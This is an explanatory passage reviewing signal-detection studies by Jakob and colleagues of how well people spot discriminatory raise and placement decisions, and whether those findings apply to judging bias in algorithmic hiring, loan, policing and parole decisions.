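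In Study 1, participants flagged refusals of a raise, which harm the employee, much more readily than raises, which benefit the employee even when undeserved. This held whether or not the decision was wrong. The difference of 0.52 in the response criterion (c) means that they flagged roughly 83% of wrong refusals but 66% of wrong raises, and 24% of right refusals but 11% of right raises.

Harm had much less effect on d′. In Study 3, the largest test, d′ was 0.07 higher for refusals than for raises, and in the first three studies combined it was 0.04 higher. Both differences are statistically significant but would hardly matter in practice.

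The shift in c may reflect a generous view of what employees deserve rather than a lower threshold for suspecting discrimination when a decision harms someone. In Study 5, when participants decided on the raises themselves, they tended to grant them in doubtful cases. Someone with this tendency will disagree with more refusals than raises, even if they are no quicker to suspect bias. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison assumes people judge merit in the same way whether or not they also have to judge a panel.

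Expectations about typical victims also shifted the criterion. Participants were more willing to flag refusals to women and raises for men than refusals to men and raises for women. In the second group of Study 2, where the panel was biased against men, this difference shrank to almost nothing but didn't reverse. Participants seem to have noticed the panel's pattern without giving up their expectations. In Study 3, where there was no pattern to learn, the difference was in between.

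The trainee placements in Study 4 followed the same lopsided pattern as the raises in Study 1, but the pattern had no significant effect on the response criterion, c. People may learn such a pattern only when a stereotype leads them to look for it. If so, reviewers could easily overlook an algorithm's bias against a group that nobody thinks of as a victim.

Study 3 found no sign that stereotypes affected d′. Men had a somewhat higher d′ than women in every version of the task, including the placements. Jakob and colleagues suspect that this reflects who took part and finished, since 39.5% of women and 23.8% of men dropped out of Study 1.

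The merit rule makes scoring straightforward, but d′ then measures how well people detect undeserved outcomes, whatever caused them. In Study 3, the panel's mistakes were unrelated to gender. A participant who correctly concluded that the panel treated men and women alike, and therefore flagged nothing as biased, would have had a hit rate of zero.

### From supervisors to algorithms

Participants in these studies believed that supervisors had made the decisions. The results would carry over to an algorithm only if reviewers expected it to wrong the same people as a biased manager would. Someone who thinks computers are impartial may not expect this, while someone who has read about biased hiring software may expect it more strongly. The reluctance to refuse raises seems more likely to carry over, because it appeared in Study 5 without any panel.

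The d′ values depend on the task. Participants had practised the merit rule and saw all the scores it used, which made detection easier, but they judged only close calls, which made it harder. All the employees and participants in the studies were white, and Jakob and colleagues caution that racial bias may produce different results.

There is some evidence that people judge the fairness of human and algorithmic decisions similarly. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, participants were on average as likely to consider an officer's decision unbiased in the algorithm condition as in the human condition, although the comparison varied between scenarios. They considered decisions less biased when the outcome was successful. Equal average ratings in the two conditions don't establish that d′ and c are the same in both.

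Jakob and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured both d′ and c for judgments of discrimination. There seems to be no such study of algorithmic decisions either, although several experiments have controlled whether the algorithm was biased. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people who applied for loans in a simulation considered the AI fairer when it treated the groups equally. In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants who noticed that the algorithm was biased rated it as less fair.

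*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) showed people an algorithm's error rates for different groups, such as 9.8% for people over 45 and 1.2% for those under 25, and asked how fair the algorithm was. Such ratings depend both on whether people can tell a biased algorithm from an unbiased one and on how readily they call any algorithm unfair. To separate the two, each person would have to judge many biased and unbiased algorithms or outputs.

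The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues measured the fairness of people's own decisions. The 48 non-expert participants made parole decisions on their own, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided on their own, but were only marginally fairer than with the recommendations alone.

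A random number generator set the amount of bias shown in each chart, so the figure did not indicate which recommendations were wrong. If participants had simply rejected more recommendations after seeing a high figure, only their criterion would have changed. But their task performance also improved, so the charts may have made them read the files more carefully.
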